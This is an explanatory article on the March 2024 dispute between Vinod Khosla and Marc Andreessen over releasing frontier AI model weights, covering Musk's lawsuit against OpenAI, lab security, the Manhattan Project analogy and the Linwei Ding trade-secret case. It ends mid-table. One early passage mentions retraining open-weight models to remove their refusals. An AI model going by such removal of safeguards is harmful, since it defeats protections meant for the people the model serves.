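# Vinod Khosla and Marc Andreessen on open-sourcing frontier AI: the March 2024 dispute

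## The two investors, the lawsuit and the meaning of open weights

In early March 2024, the American venture capitalists Vinod Khosla and Marc Andreessen argued on the social network X about whether companies should release their most capable AI models for anyone to download. The argument started when Elon Musk sued OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in part for keeping its technology secret. Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, called the suit a "massive distraction", and Andreessen replied that Khosla was "lobbying to ban open source". Garfinkle (2024), in *Marc Andreessen and Vinod Khosla are tussling over a future*, called the argument "an intellectual, even religious, dispute".

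### What "open" means for an AI model

A language model such as the one behind ChatGPT consists mostly of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Hyperdimensional's *Free as in Speech, or Free as in Beer?* puts their count in the billions, or trillions for the largest models. Running a finished model takes little more than the weights, a fairly short program and enough computing power. So anyone who has the weights can run the model privately or train it further to change how it behaves.

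OpenAI did not release the weights of GPT-4, its best model in early 2024. Customers used the model through an app or a programming interface. GPT-4 was therefore a closed model, as was Anthropic's Claude. A company that runs a closed model can watch for misuse, cut off a customer or withdraw the model.

Meta, the owner of Facebook, by contrast, let people download the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023. The French startup Mistral did the same with its early models, Mistral 7B and Mixtral. These are open-weight models, and their developers cannot recall them. This worried Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn cofounder and another early backer of OpenAI. He told Alex Konrad for a June 2024 Forbes article that a freely available model might help someone make a bioweapon, and that after an open release "you can't take it back".

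In *Supporting the Open Source AI Community*, Bornstein and Radovanovic (2023), two members of Andreessen's firm, praised the things people do with open weights, including teaching models to follow instructions, getting them to run on weak hardware and "removing censorship from LLM outputs" (an LLM is a large language model). But someone like Hoffman fears that people will strip out a model's refusals, and it's hard to see how a developer could allow the welcome changes and prevent the unwelcome ones once the weights are on other people's machines.

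"Open source" is an older and stricter term than "open weights". a16z's *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* says that in ordinary software it means anyone may use, study, modify and share a program with relatively little restriction. Weights alone allow only part of this. Studying how a model was made, or rebuilding it, also requires the training data and code, which Meta and Mistral did not publish. Meta's licence for Llama 2 also required the very largest companies to ask for permission first. A purist would therefore say that Llama 2 was never open source, but by then most people in the field used the term for any model with downloadable weights. Khosla and Andreessen did too, so in their quarrel "open source" nearly always means open weights.

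In March 2024 the strongest models were closed. Konrad described Llama as a competitor to GPT-3, the generation before GPT-4, and even Mistral kept its newest and largest model, Mistral Large, closed when it launched that February. Khosla objected to opening state-of-the-art models, so he and Andreessen were mostly arguing about a release that no leading company had yet made.

### What the two men owned

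Khosla cofounded the computer maker Sun Microsystems in the 1980s and later founded the investment firm Khosla Ventures. In 2019 the firm invested $50 million in OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit. This was twice as much as any first investment Khosla had made before, according to *If You Want Something, Try To Make It Happen* (Joaquin, 2024). Khosla told Joaquin about sending the firm's investors an apologetic letter, warning them that the deal was large and risky and "makes no sense". By mid-2024 Konrad estimated that the stake could eventually be worth 100 times what Khosla had paid, or about $5 billion.

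Khosla was also loyal to OpenAI's management. When the board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, Khosla posted that his firm wanted Altman back and would "back him in whatever he does next", according to Axios' *Why Silicon Valley doesn't agree on AI's future*.

Andreessen became famous as a programmer. As a student at the University of Illinois in the early 1990s, he led the team that built Mosaic, which Wladawsky-Berger (2023) calls the first easy-to-use graphical web browser that could run on a wide range of computers. He then cofounded Netscape, which brought the web to a mass market, and later the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). The firm invested heavily in AI. TIME, citing The Information, reported that it backed 18 AI startups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023.

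Andreessen had ties to both of the main Western suppliers of open-weight models. He sat on the board of Meta, and in December 2023 his firm, a16z, led an investment round of more than $400 million in Mistral.

But a16z had reportedly bought OpenAI shares as well, in 2023. Garfinkle wrote that it bought them from existing shareholders on the secondary market. Both investors therefore stood to gain if OpenAI did well, and Garfinkle found it odd that they were fighting. Andreessen's firm declined to discuss the holding with Konrad.

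Andreessen's position is less odd given a16z's other holdings. A ban on open frontier models would have protected OpenAI from free competitors, which suited Khosla. It would have hurt Mistral and Meta's AI strategy, and probably many startups that build products on cheap open models. The size of a16z's OpenAI stake isn't public, but it would have to be very large to outweigh those losses. Each man's position therefore roughly matched his financial interests.

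That doesn't make either of them insincere. Khosla had backed GitLab, a company built on open-source software, and told Joaquin that wanting to restrict models was unusual for a supporter of open source. Andreessen had published his case for open AI six months before the Mistral deal, though he was already on Meta's board.

### What they had argued before

Khosla opposed open-source AI models because of the United States' rivalry with China, not because he feared that AI would wipe out humanity. In a conversation at the Cerebral Valley AI Summit on 15 November 2023, summarized in Newcomer's *Two Titans on the Future of AI*, he said that the two countries were in a "techno-economic war". He dismissed talk of existential risk as "nonsensical", blaming it on academics with nothing better to do, but he did count biological and cyber risks as real.

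He repeated the ranking a month later at a Fortune conference. He said a sentient AI was about as likely as an asteroid to kill everyone, and that the risk from China was "orders of magnitude" higher, according to *Legendary Silicon Valley investor Vinod Khosla says the existential risk* (Robison, 2023). His example was China interfering in elections by using thousands of bots to influence individual voters. He added that over 25 years, whoever wins the AI race "will win the economic race".

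Khosla's argument is that leadership in AI brings economic power, which in turn brings political influence. An American company that publishes the weights of its best model gives Chinese laboratories something they would otherwise have to build, so it should keep the weights private. This assumes that Chinese laboratories can't build equally good models anyway or steal the weights. If they can, keeping a model closed gives America little advantage. In late 2023 Khosla mostly took that assumption for granted. He told Joaquin in December 2024 that he had lobbied for a ban on open-sourcing state-of-the-art models.

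Andreessen set out his position at much greater length on 6 June 2023, in *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023). It describes AI as "math – code – computers", which people build, own and control. He argues that a machine isn't alive and has no goals, so the idea that it might decide to kill us is a category error.

Andreessen conceded that AI will make it easier for bad people to do bad things, but he thought a ban would be hopeless. Unlike plutonium, which is hard to get, math and code are "the easiest material in the world to come by", and anyone can learn to build AI from free courses and papers. He thought stopping that would take a world government that monitors every computer. He preferred to prosecute crimes under existing law and to use AI for defence, such as detecting cyberattacks.

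In the essay, Andreessen also made the charge he would later make against Khosla. He borrowed an old idea from economics and divided the supporters of AI regulation into "Baptists", who sincerely believe in the danger, and "Bootleggers", who profit from the rules. (American Baptists campaigned for the prohibition of alcohol in the 1920s, and bootleggers got rich from it.) The bootleggers of AI, he wrote, are chief executives who would make more money if regulation shielded them from startups and open-source competitors. Economists call this regulatory capture. As a precedent, he cited the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed to rein in the big banks and which, he argued, they turned to their own benefit. Alan Jacobs, who published a copy of the essay with sharp notes in the margins, objected that Andreessen never asked about his own motives, although he earns more if AI succeeds.

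Andreessen ended by arguing that large companies and startups should build AI as fast as they can, and that open-source AI should spread freely, with "no regulatory barriers to open source whatsoever". He wrote that the "single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance", and he wanted American and Western AI to dominate everywhere, eventually even inside China.

Khosla and Andreessen drew opposite conclusions about open weights from almost the same premises. Neither believed that AI would turn on humanity, and both thought the greatest danger was a Chinese victory.

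Andreessen wanted open-source AI to spread without limit and wanted China to lose, but his essay doesn't explain how to keep freely downloadable models from helping the Chinese companies he hoped to beat. His point about plutonium is a good reply to people who want to ban AI outright, but a weaker one to Khosla, who wanted American companies to go on building AI and to keep the weights of the best models private. Free courses teach people how such models work, but they don't supply the weights of GPT-4. In 2023, neither man had much evidence to offer on whether others could soon produce something as good.

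### Musk's case against OpenAI

Musk filed the lawsuit on 29 February 2024, though some accounts give the date as 1 March. His *Complaint* (2024) bears the San Francisco Superior Court's filing stamp for 29 February, and OpenAI's lawyers gave the same date a week later in *Defendants' Application for Complex Designation* (2024). The 1 March date probably comes from news coverage. Musk filed late on the Thursday, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Sues OpenAI, Altman for Breaching Founding Mission* (2024), and many outlets reported it on the Friday.

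Musk had helped found OpenAI in 2015 and says he supplied most of its money in its first several years. He alleged that he, Altman and Greg Brockman, another cofounder, had made a "Founding Agreement" with two main terms. OpenAI would be a nonprofit that developed artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with humanlike ability across many tasks, for the benefit of humanity. It would also be open source, "balancing only countervailing safety considerations".

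Musk pieced this agreement together from several documents, which contain little about openness. OpenAI promised in its certificate of incorporation to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". The wording "seek to" and "when applicable" gave OpenAI a lot of discretion. Musk also quoted an exchange in which Altman proposed that a foundation own the technology and use it "for the good of the world", and Musk replied "Agree on all". The quoted lines concern ownership and safety, and don't mention publishing anything.

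The alleged breach came with the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. OpenAI had licensed GPT-3 exclusively to Microsoft, but it had also published a detailed paper from which others could build similar models. It did not disclose GPT-4's architecture or training method, and it charged for use. Because Musk's version of the agreement allowed secrecy for safety reasons, his claim depended on OpenAI's motive. He alleged that the motive was mainly commercial, but only "on information and belief", the phrase lawyers use when a client lacks direct knowledge.

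Musk asked the court to order OpenAI to keep making its research and technology available to the public, and to stop using its assets for the financial benefit of Altman, Brockman or Microsoft. He also wanted a ruling that GPT-4 was already AGI, since Microsoft's licence covered only technology short of that. He promised to give any damages to charity. The order he sought might have covered GPT-4's weights, though he didn't ask for them by name. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI called the suit "frivolous" and "incoherent".

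Musk withdrew the case that June and brought a new one in federal court in August 2024. It went to trial in Oakland in April 2026, and by then the argument had largely shifted from open source to OpenAI's conversion into a profit-making company. The deciding issue was whether Musk had sued within the three-year limit for breach of charitable trust. OpenAI argued that he was too late, since his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and the for-profit arm dated from 2019. Musk answered that the breach was complete, or at least visible to him, only when Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023, as Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* explains.

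On 18 May 2026 a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to side unanimously with OpenAI on the timing of the claims, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case, Michigan Public (2026) reported. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that the jury did not rule on the merits, so the verdict left open whether OpenAI had ever owed anyone an open model. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit.

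## The posts of March 2024 and the replies

### The weekend of 2 and 3 March

The argument began on Saturday 2 March, two days after Musk filed the lawsuit, and continued into the evening of Monday 4 March. That Saturday, Khosla posted that his firm fully supported Altman and OpenAI, and that the lawsuits distracted the company from "getting to AGI and its benefits". Quartz quoted the rest of the post, in which Khosla praised Altman and Brockman's team for releasing better products faster than anyone else in AI.

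In a ruder post that day, Khosla wrote that Musk's suit felt like "a bit of sour grapes" for "not getting in early enough, not staying committed and now a rival effort". The rival effort was xAI, the AI company Musk had started in 2023. Newcomer (2024), in *New Partners at Khosla Ventures + Vinod Khosla Scraps on X*, traced the fight to this post, while Confino (2024), in *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker*, traced it to the praise for OpenAI.

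Andreessen replied to the praise, writing, "Vinod is lobbying to ban open source." Khosla's post hadn't mentioned open source, but the topic was closely related, since Musk wanted a court to make OpenAI open its research again.

Khosla replied the same day. He didn't deny the lobbying, and he asked whether Andreessen would "open source the manhattan project", the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs. He wrote that AI was more serious for national security because the United States was in a "tech economic war with China" that it had to win. "This is exactly what patriotism is about, not slogans," he added.

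*The Open-Source AI Debate Pits Tech Leaders Against Each Other*, a blog post from the business school IESE, credits Khosla with another remark often attached to this exchange. According to the post, he said that anyone who wants the fastest possible progress should hand their work to as many people as possible, then added, "That is basic science. But this is not basic science." The blog post doesn't date the remark, and neither Fortune nor Quartz quoted it in their reports of that weekend. If it's genuine, Khosla conceded that openness speeds up research and objected only to who would share in the progress. That would fit his other statements, but confirming the attribution requires his original post.

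Andreessen gave his long answer on Sunday 3 March. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted it in full in *AI #54* and reported that it had 1.2 million views. Andreessen asked readers to assume "for discussion" that AI in 2024 was like atomic technology in 1943, that America should therefore handle it like the Manhattan Project, and that the danger was the Chinese Communist Party getting hold of it. He then asked what OpenAI was doing to stop Chinese spies.

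If AI were comparable to the Manhattan Project, Andreessen wrote, one would expect security vetting for everyone "from the CEO to the cook", monthly polygraph tests, Marines on guard around the clock, rooms shielded against electronic eavesdropping, and an alarm whenever somebody carried an Apple AirTag into the building. Someone like Boris Pash, the army counterintelligence officer who questioned Robert Oppenheimer in 1943, would be "interrogating and terrorizing people in all directions". Even that might not be enough, he argued, because Soviet spies got the design of the bomb despite the Manhattan Project's tight security.

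Andreessen wrote that the American labs had nothing of the kind. He called them "the security equivalent of swiss cheese" and said China could get in by bribing the cleaners to plug USB sticks into laptops. He assumed that China was already getting "nightly downloads of all American AI research and code". He ended: "The conclusion is obvious: OpenAI must be immediately nationalized."

Andreessen did not mean the post literally. In a reply to it the same day, he wrote, "Of course every part of this is absurd," and listed his actual views. He wrote that "AI isn't nukes, it's math," and that companies of any size, independent developers and open-source communities should all be free to work on AI. He also opposed governments nationalizing AI companies, "de jure or de facto" (formally or in practice).

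In Confino's article, the third point breaks off after "government-protected". The next word may well have been "cartel", since Andreessen had complained on a podcast in July 2023 that "Big companies basically want a government-protected cartel" (Fortune, 2023). So he probably meant by de facto nationalization that the state would shield a few private companies from competition, which is the result he expected from Khosla's policy.

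Some press coverage missed Andreessen's irony or mentioned it late. Hetzner (2024), in *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the 'security equivalent of swiss cheese'*, described Andreessen as worried and quoted his call for nationalization near the top. Hetzner explained only further down that Andreessen didn't want the government to intervene and was mocking people like Khosla, whom he called "AI authoritarians". Business Insider wrote that Andreessen "ran with the analogy" and left out that he had disavowed government intervention. Garfinkle called the line about nationalization a provocation, and mentioned that Andreessen had also answered Khosla with a film still of a naked Oppenheimer on a sofa.

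### How Khosla answered

Andreessen's post was a reductio ad absurdum, in which he accepted the comparison between AI and the atomic bomb for the sake of argument to show that it leads to a ridiculous conclusion. If AI is like the bomb, he argued, the labs need military security, which private companies can't provide, so the state must take them over. By his reasoning, anyone who finds that conclusion ridiculous should reject the comparison.

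Khosla ignored the part about nationalization but agreed that the government's cyber protection should be "given and required" for every state-of-the-art model, meaning that a lab could not turn it down. He also wrote that development of the best models "should not be slowed", because hostile states were a far bigger danger. Robison had reported the same ranking of the dangers in December 2023.

The writer at IESE found it interesting that Khosla used the Manhattan Project, which the government owned, as his model but did not go as far as nationalization. Khosla gave a reason seven months later in an interview with Albergotti (2024), *Vinod Khosla on OpenAI, national security and AI's climate impact*. He said that capitalists are better than governments at taking this sort of risk, because governments are too slow and can't pay the salaries, which were a million dollars or more for some engineers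 three years out of a PhD.

This is a reasonable answer to Andreessen's reductio. His last step, from guarding the labs to nationalizing them, doesn't follow, because the government can have Lockheed Martin design secret aircraft under strict security rules without owning the company.

But the joke also contained an argument that Khosla needed to answer. If China already has everything the American labs produce, keeping the weights private only withholds them from everyone else, including American startups and universities. Khosla's reply amounted to saying that the labs should fix their security first. That depends on whether they could, and neither man offered evidence on this.

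It is also unclear how much of the espionage claim Andreessen believed. He had called every part of his post absurd. Then on 6 March the US Justice Department announced charges against Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, for stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working with two companies based in China. Andreessen put his sentences about bribed cleaners and nightly downloads next to the news and presented them as a prediction that had come true.

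thezvi accused him of trying to have it both ways. Andreessen had made the claim inside "a counterfactual argument designed to mock anyone taking security seriously", and now wanted credit for it as a sober assessment. The blogger added that Ding had taken documents, which is "a far cry from the model weights of Gemini", Google's best model. And if stealing from the labs were really so easy, other governments and private thieves would be doing it too, and the public would know.

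The first two objections are good. Employees copying files is a familiar problem for any technology company, and it is little evidence of whether a bribed cleaner could copy a whole model. The third is weaker. A government that had stolen a model would have good reason to keep it secret, so the absence of known thefts is only modest evidence that there were none.

The blogger ended up close to Khosla on policy, arguing that the government should make the labs adopt proper security and offer them military-grade experts, "and largely not be asking".

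### Who decides what AI is aligned to

By Monday 4 March the conversation had moved to alignment, the work of making an AI system act on the goals and values that people intend. Khosla wondered which groups would choose those values. Andreessen suggested another group, "crazed activist lunatics" at a few giant technology companies in Northern California and Washington State.

Confino described this as common ground between them. It was a thin kind of agreement at best.

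Both disliked the idea of a small group setting everyone's values. But Khosla had written that "the future of the world's values and political system" depended on winning against China, while Andreessen complained about people in American companies.

Andreessen had a recent example to support that complaint. Google's Gemini had just caused an uproar with its image generator and offended the Indian government with its answer to a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. On 1 March, India's IT ministry issued an advisory telling companies to get the government's "explicit permission" before offering untested or unreliable AI models to Indian users. Andreessen pointed to the advisory that weekend, according to Hetzner. It wasn't legally binding, but it showed how quickly a government might use approval rules to protect a politician from an unwelcome answer.

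Open weights are one response to this worry, since people who dislike a model's values can retrain it. Khosla's policy would leave the choice of values for the best models to the companies that built them and any governments able to pressure those companies.

### Musk, LeCun and the critics

Musk commented on both subjects. Under Andreessen's post about spies, he wrote that it "would certainly be easy for a state actor to steal their [OpenAI's] IP". All three men therefore agreed, at least in public, that OpenAI's security was poor.

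The investor Jason Calacanis responded to the "sour grapes" remark before Musk did, writing "not getting in early enough?! he was a founder!" Musk replied to Calacanis that "Vinod doesn't know what he is talking about here". Musk was right on that point, since he had helped found OpenAI years before Khosla invested. Khosla had a better case on Musk's commitment. OpenAI said in a statement that week that Musk had wanted majority ownership and to be chief executive, and had left in February 2018 after failing to get them.

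OpenAI also published an old email exchange that weakened Musk's standing as a champion of openness. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had told Musk that it would make sense to become less open as the company got closer to building AI and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", and Musk had answered "Yup".

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, took Andreessen's side. "No one is asking for closed-source AI to be banned," he wrote, but some people were "heavily lobbying" governments to restrict open models. He said some cited military and economic security, and others "the fantasy of existential risk". Khosla, who had dismissed existential risk, belonged to the first group.

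LeCun was right that the two camps were asking for different things. A supporter of open models could let OpenAI keep its technology secret, but Khosla's policy would stop Meta from releasing its best models openly. Musk's lawsuit is a partial exception, because he wanted a court to make OpenAI open its technology, but he based the demand on promises OpenAI had allegedly made, not on a rule for all companies. LeCun's employer, Meta, also had a stake in the dispute because it released its Llama models with open weights.

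LeCun also argued in favor of open models. According to IESE's summary, he said that people will get more and more of their information through AI, so they need a variety of models for the same reason they need a variety of newspapers, and that a single company's model would spread that company's biases to everyone. He had also told the US Senate that the free exchange of papers, code and trained models kept America ahead.

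Andreessen made a separate argument about security in a conversation with the economist Tyler Cowen, which his firm, a16z, published on 13 March as *America Needs More Techno-Optimism* (2024). He said that "it is really hard to do security without open source". For 50 years, he said, one school of computer security had wanted to hide a program's source code so that attackers couldn't find its flaws. The rival school holds that publishing the code is safer, because many more people can then find and fix the flaws. New Savanna's *Andreessen on Open Source AI* (2024) reproduced the passage on 14 March.

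Openness has a strong record with ordinary software, but the argument for it applies only partly to AI models. Nobody can spot a mistake by reading billions of weights, as a programmer can by reading source code. Researchers can still learn a good deal by experimenting on an open model, but they can't repair the copies that other people have already downloaded.

People who feared AI itself mocked such arguments. In the week of the exchange on X, Robert Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on the world's most pressing problems, joked that we should spread the plans for biological weapons widely "so that people can look for security flaws". To those who say that regulating AI means banning math, Wiblin replied, "I want to ban math in that I want murder to be illegal", since a murderer's brain is in effect doing calculations too. thezvi collected both remarks. The first depends on a frontier model being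 as dangerous as a bioweapon, which is the point in dispute. The second is fairer, because calling something math doesn't settle whether it can do harm.

Reilly (2024), the managing editor of the investigative news site The Markup, criticized both investors in *Apocalypse Not* on 9 March. Reilly argued that their grand talk about bombs distracted people from software that was already causing harm, such as a scoring system for subsidized housing in Los Angeles and a tool in Wisconsin that predicts which pupils will drop out. Reilly also suspected a marketing motive, because a technology that sounds more dangerous attracts more attention and money.

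The suspicion about marketing seems fair, since a comparison with the Manhattan Project flatters any company in which the speaker owns shares. But Reilly treated Khosla's remark as a prediction of doom, when Khosla was mainly talking about keeping a valuable technology from a rival. People who worry about housing scores still need to answer whether American companies should give their best models to China.

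### Was Khosla lobbying for a ban?

Khosla told Joaquin in December 2024 that he had lobbied against open-sourcing state-of-the-art models, and that he had spent two years talking to Republicans and Democrats. He mentioned a national security advisor, the CIA and "a lot of senators very involved in the issue", and said both parties were "hugely receptive". By that account the talks began in late 2022, so they were probably well under way when Andreessen accused him of lobbying. Khosla named no senator or bill, so it is hard to tell how much influence he had.

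Andreessen was wrong about the scope, however. Khosla did not want to restrict open source in general. He told Albergotti that he wanted to restrict "only state-of-the-art models". Read literally, his rule would not have covered Llama 2, since GPT-4 was clearly better, and it would have let companies open-source a closed model once newer ones had overtaken it.

This was less generous to Meta and Mistral than it sounds, because they could give models away only while those models were worse than OpenAI's. The ban would therefore start to apply just when free models became a serious threat to OpenAI, in which Khosla had invested. It is also true, as Khosla could reply, that free models would become useful to China at the same point.

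He seems to have been open to something milder than a ban. He told Joaquin he was encouraged when OpenAI delayed a new model by a month or two so that national security officials could examine it first. He said more companies were doing this, "although not Meta", and that it might allow open-source AI to coexist with national security. He also wanted the Chinese to do their own research, and said, "I'd prefer it if they published their research and we didn't."

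This programme is in some tension with Khosla's view of governments. He complained to Albergotti that AI companies change their plans every six months and governments can't change policy that fast. Yet under his rule some official would have to decide which models count as state of the art, and revise the list about every six months. A simple threshold, such as the amount of computing power used in training, would be easier to administer, but it would go out of date as developers learned to build equally capable models with less computing power.

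### The regulatory-capture argument

Andreessen's broader charge was regulatory capture, as in his 2023 essay. On the July 2023 podcast, he had said that big companies want "a regulatory barrier" so that anyone in the AI business needs "fleets of lawyers and policy-affairs people". A rule that looks like a burden on Google protects it, because Google can afford the lawyers and a startup can't.

The writer at IESE made a similar case against licences for models above a certain level of capability, arguing that such licences favour established companies, hold back startups and are hardest on people who want to share their models freely. The writer concluded that, whatever the merits of the safety concerns, the rules are "hard to distinguish from maximal value capture by the incumbents".

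This is a good argument against licensing, but Khosla proposed other measures in the March posts. The cost of compulsory security would burden small labs more than large ones, but any lab training a frontier model already spends so much on computing that guards and background checks might add little. A ban on releasing weights would not require a startup that keeps its model closed to hire lawyers. It would protect OpenAI from free rivals, but not from Anthropic or a new closed competitor. OpenAI would benefit commercially, but the result would fall well short of the cartel Andreessen described.

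Khosla's financial stake also doesn't prove that the danger is unreal. A rule can be good even if it enriches an investor, which is consistent with Andreessen's own story of the Baptists and the bootleggers. The stake does justify asking for better evidence than Khosla offered in March 2024, which was an analogy and an appeal to patriotism.

The same demand applies to Andreessen, given his ties to Mistral and Meta. Khosla did not mention those ties in the posts that the press quoted.

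## Does the Manhattan Project comparison hold?

### Khosla's argument

Khosla argued that leadership in AI brings economic power and then political influence, that China is America's main rival for leadership, and that releasing a frontier model's weights gives part of that lead away. He concluded that American companies should keep those weights private.

He stated the first premise most plainly in May 2024, at a forum on AI and defence in the US Capitol complex. Konrad quotes him as saying that "winning the race for AI means economic power", which "lets you influence social policy or ideology". Upstream's *AI in the Techno-Economic War with China* (2024) summarises the session and describes the stakes as economic and military control over Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America.

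None of these steps depends on the comparison to the atomic bomb. The same argument would apply to designs for jet engines or advanced chips, which companies also keep from their rivals. The comparison mainly adds urgency. Hardly anyone would have published the design of the bomb in 1944, so a listener who accepts the comparison is likely to accept secrecy without considering its drawbacks.

Khosla also claimed that AI was a greater security risk than the bomb. "A bomb affects one area. AI will affect all areas simultaneously," he told Konrad. He may have meant areas on a map or areas of life, and AI probably reaches further than a bomb in both. But electricity also affects everything, and few people would call it more dangerous than a bomb for that reason.

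Because AI has so many uses, keeping it secret also does more harm. Only governments have a use for an atomic bomb, so American civilians lost very little when its design was kept secret. Hospitals, universities and startups all have uses for a frontier model. Khosla answered that plenty of open-source tools would remain and that companies could license the rest commercially. That is sensible, but it weakens the comparison, because no one licenses atomic bombs commercially. Under his proposal, a frontier model looks more like a trade secret that the law forbids its owner to give away.

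### Nationalize the labs or leave them alone?

Andreessen attacked the comparison in a March 2024 post. He argued that either AI is "a big scary existential threat" and the big labs must be "nationalized and militarized" immediately, or it is "just software and math" and the lobbying must stop.

The Manhattan Project is an awkward comparison for Khosla, who had called AI more serious for national security. Private contractors such as DuPont did much of the building, but the government decided who could work on the bomb, who could learn about it and what to do with it. Khosla would have left most such decisions about AI to OpenAI and its competitors. His later explanation, that governments are slow and can't pay the salaries, justifies having private companies build the models, but not letting them control something he expected to shape the world's political system.

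The dilemma still fails, for two reasons. Khosla had dismissed existential risk as nonsense and feared losing to China, so the first option doesn't describe his view. Danger also comes in degrees, as do possible government responses. Nuclear power grew directly out of the bomb programme, yet American companies own and run reactors under licence and strict security rules. Compulsory security for frontier labs, which Khosla endorsed in his reply to Andreessen, would be a similar middle course, and probably a lighter one.

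Andreessen would not find the example of nuclear power reassuring. In an interview with Tyler Cowen on 30 January 2024, published as *Marc Andreessen on AI and Dynamism* (Conversations with Tyler, 2024), he said the United States should build the 1,000 nuclear plants that President Nixon once proposed. He added that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, "guarantees that won't happen".

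That complaint contains a better objection than the dilemma, which is that a middle course might begin with guards and background checks and grow into a licensing system that keeps newcomers out. That risk is a reason to write the rules narrowly, but it doesn't show that the only choices are nationalization and no rules at all.

### What the atomic spies gained

Andreessen also argued in his post that secrecy was pointless because China was already stealing everything. He called the post absurd, but he had made a similar claim seriously a month earlier, when he told Cowen that "software companies are very easily penetrated" and gave the same example of the cleaning staff. So he probably did believe that the labs were easy to steal from, even if he didn't want the government to take them over.

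Soviet spies stole bomb secrets from the Manhattan Project despite its tight security. The project's counterintelligence agents posed as electricians, exterminators and gamblers to observe suspects, and one worked as a hotel clerk for more than two years, according to a document quoted by the Federation of American Scientists. The physicist Klaus Fuchs still gave the Soviets a rather detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and their first bomb copied that design, as the historian David Holloway explained in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018).

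Oscar Seborer passed on secrets from the Manhattan Project between 1944 and 1946, but historians did not identify him as a fourth spy in the project until 2019, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019). This weakens Zvi Mowshowitz's argument that the public would have heard if stealing from AI labs were easy.

Estimates of how much time the spies saved are rough. Holloway believes the stolen secrets cut "months or even years" from the Soviet programme, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). The Federation of American Scientists puts the saving at about two years, "according to some estimates". Holloway also thinks Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without the spies, but more slowly.

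The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted from July 1945 to August 1949. If spying saved the Soviets two years, it shortened the monopoly from about six years to about four. America still kept a valuable lead over a rival that had seen the design, which is some evidence against Andreessen's view that secrecy is useless once spies get in.

But keeping the design secret probably explains little of that lead. Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, attributes the Soviet delay mostly to a shortage of uranium, damaged heavy industry and competing civilian needs. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had secured 97% of the world's known uranium. By 1951 the Soviet project involved more than 600,000 people, and according to Holloway's figures about half of them were mining or prospecting for uranium.

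Someone who steals a model's weights needs much less. The weights are the finished product, and anyone with enough suitable chips can run them. The thief can also check that the weights are genuine by running the model. By contrast, when a British report on the feasibility of a uranium bomb reached Moscow in October 1941, no one acted on it, partly because Lavrentiy Beria, who oversaw Soviet intelligence, suspected a trap.

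Stealing a frontier model could therefore help a rival more quickly than stealing the bomb's design did. The rival would still need advanced chips, the nearest equivalent of uranium, to serve many users and train the next model. This strengthens Khosla's case for compulsory security, but it also means his policy of keeping weights private depends heavily on that security.

The history of the atomic bomb also gives Khosla reason to be cautious about how long a lead will last. Groves told the Senate in November 1945 that the Soviets would probably need 15 to 20 years to build a bomb if they worked in complete secrecy. They needed less than four. Gordin found that people with more access to the secrets tended to give longer estimates, and thinks Groves failed to allow for how ruthlessly Stalin could direct the Soviet economy towards the project. Khosla told Konrad, "I don't buy the cat's-out-of-the-bag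 argument," and thought restrictions could keep rivals behind. They might, but as an investor in the leading lab, he is badly placed to judge for how long.

### The case of Linwei Ding

Andreessen treated the March 2024 charges against Linwei Ding as proof of his earlier claims about Chinese spying. The court record since then is more complicated.

Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between about May 2022 and April 2023 he took more than two thousand pages of confidential material, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. While still at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company and then founded one of his own. He told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

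The files described Google's custom AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. The department didn't mention any model's weights in its account of the stolen secrets.

Prosecutors expanded the charges in February 2025 to seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. A jury convicted Ding on all 14 on 29 January 2026. On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions, finding too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit China's government. He upheld the seven trade-secret convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). In his ruling, Chhabria described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reported.

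On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding was by then appealing the conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

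The case supports Andreessen's low opinion of security at American AI companies. If a disorganized employee could take so much from Google over about a year, a trained spy could presumably have taken more. But the case doesn't show that China was receiving everything, or even that its government was behind this theft. What Ding took was also closer to what Fuchs gave the Soviets than to a finished model, because anyone using it would still have had to build the chips and data centre.

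There is little public evidence of how well the labs protected their weights in 2025 and 2026. The verdict and the sanctions came in 2026, but the thefts took place years earlier. It seems safest to assume that some secrets leak and others don't. If so, keeping weights closed still keeps some secrets from China.

### Theft, open release and paid access

Even a successful theft would not have the same effect as publishing the weights. Paid access differs from both and has no counterpart in the history of the bomb.

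| | Who gets the model? | What can they do with it? | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the weights | The thief and anyone the thief chooses | Run and retrain it, at the risk of exposure if they do so openly | No |
| Open release | Anyone, in any country | Run it, retrain it and build products on it openly | No |
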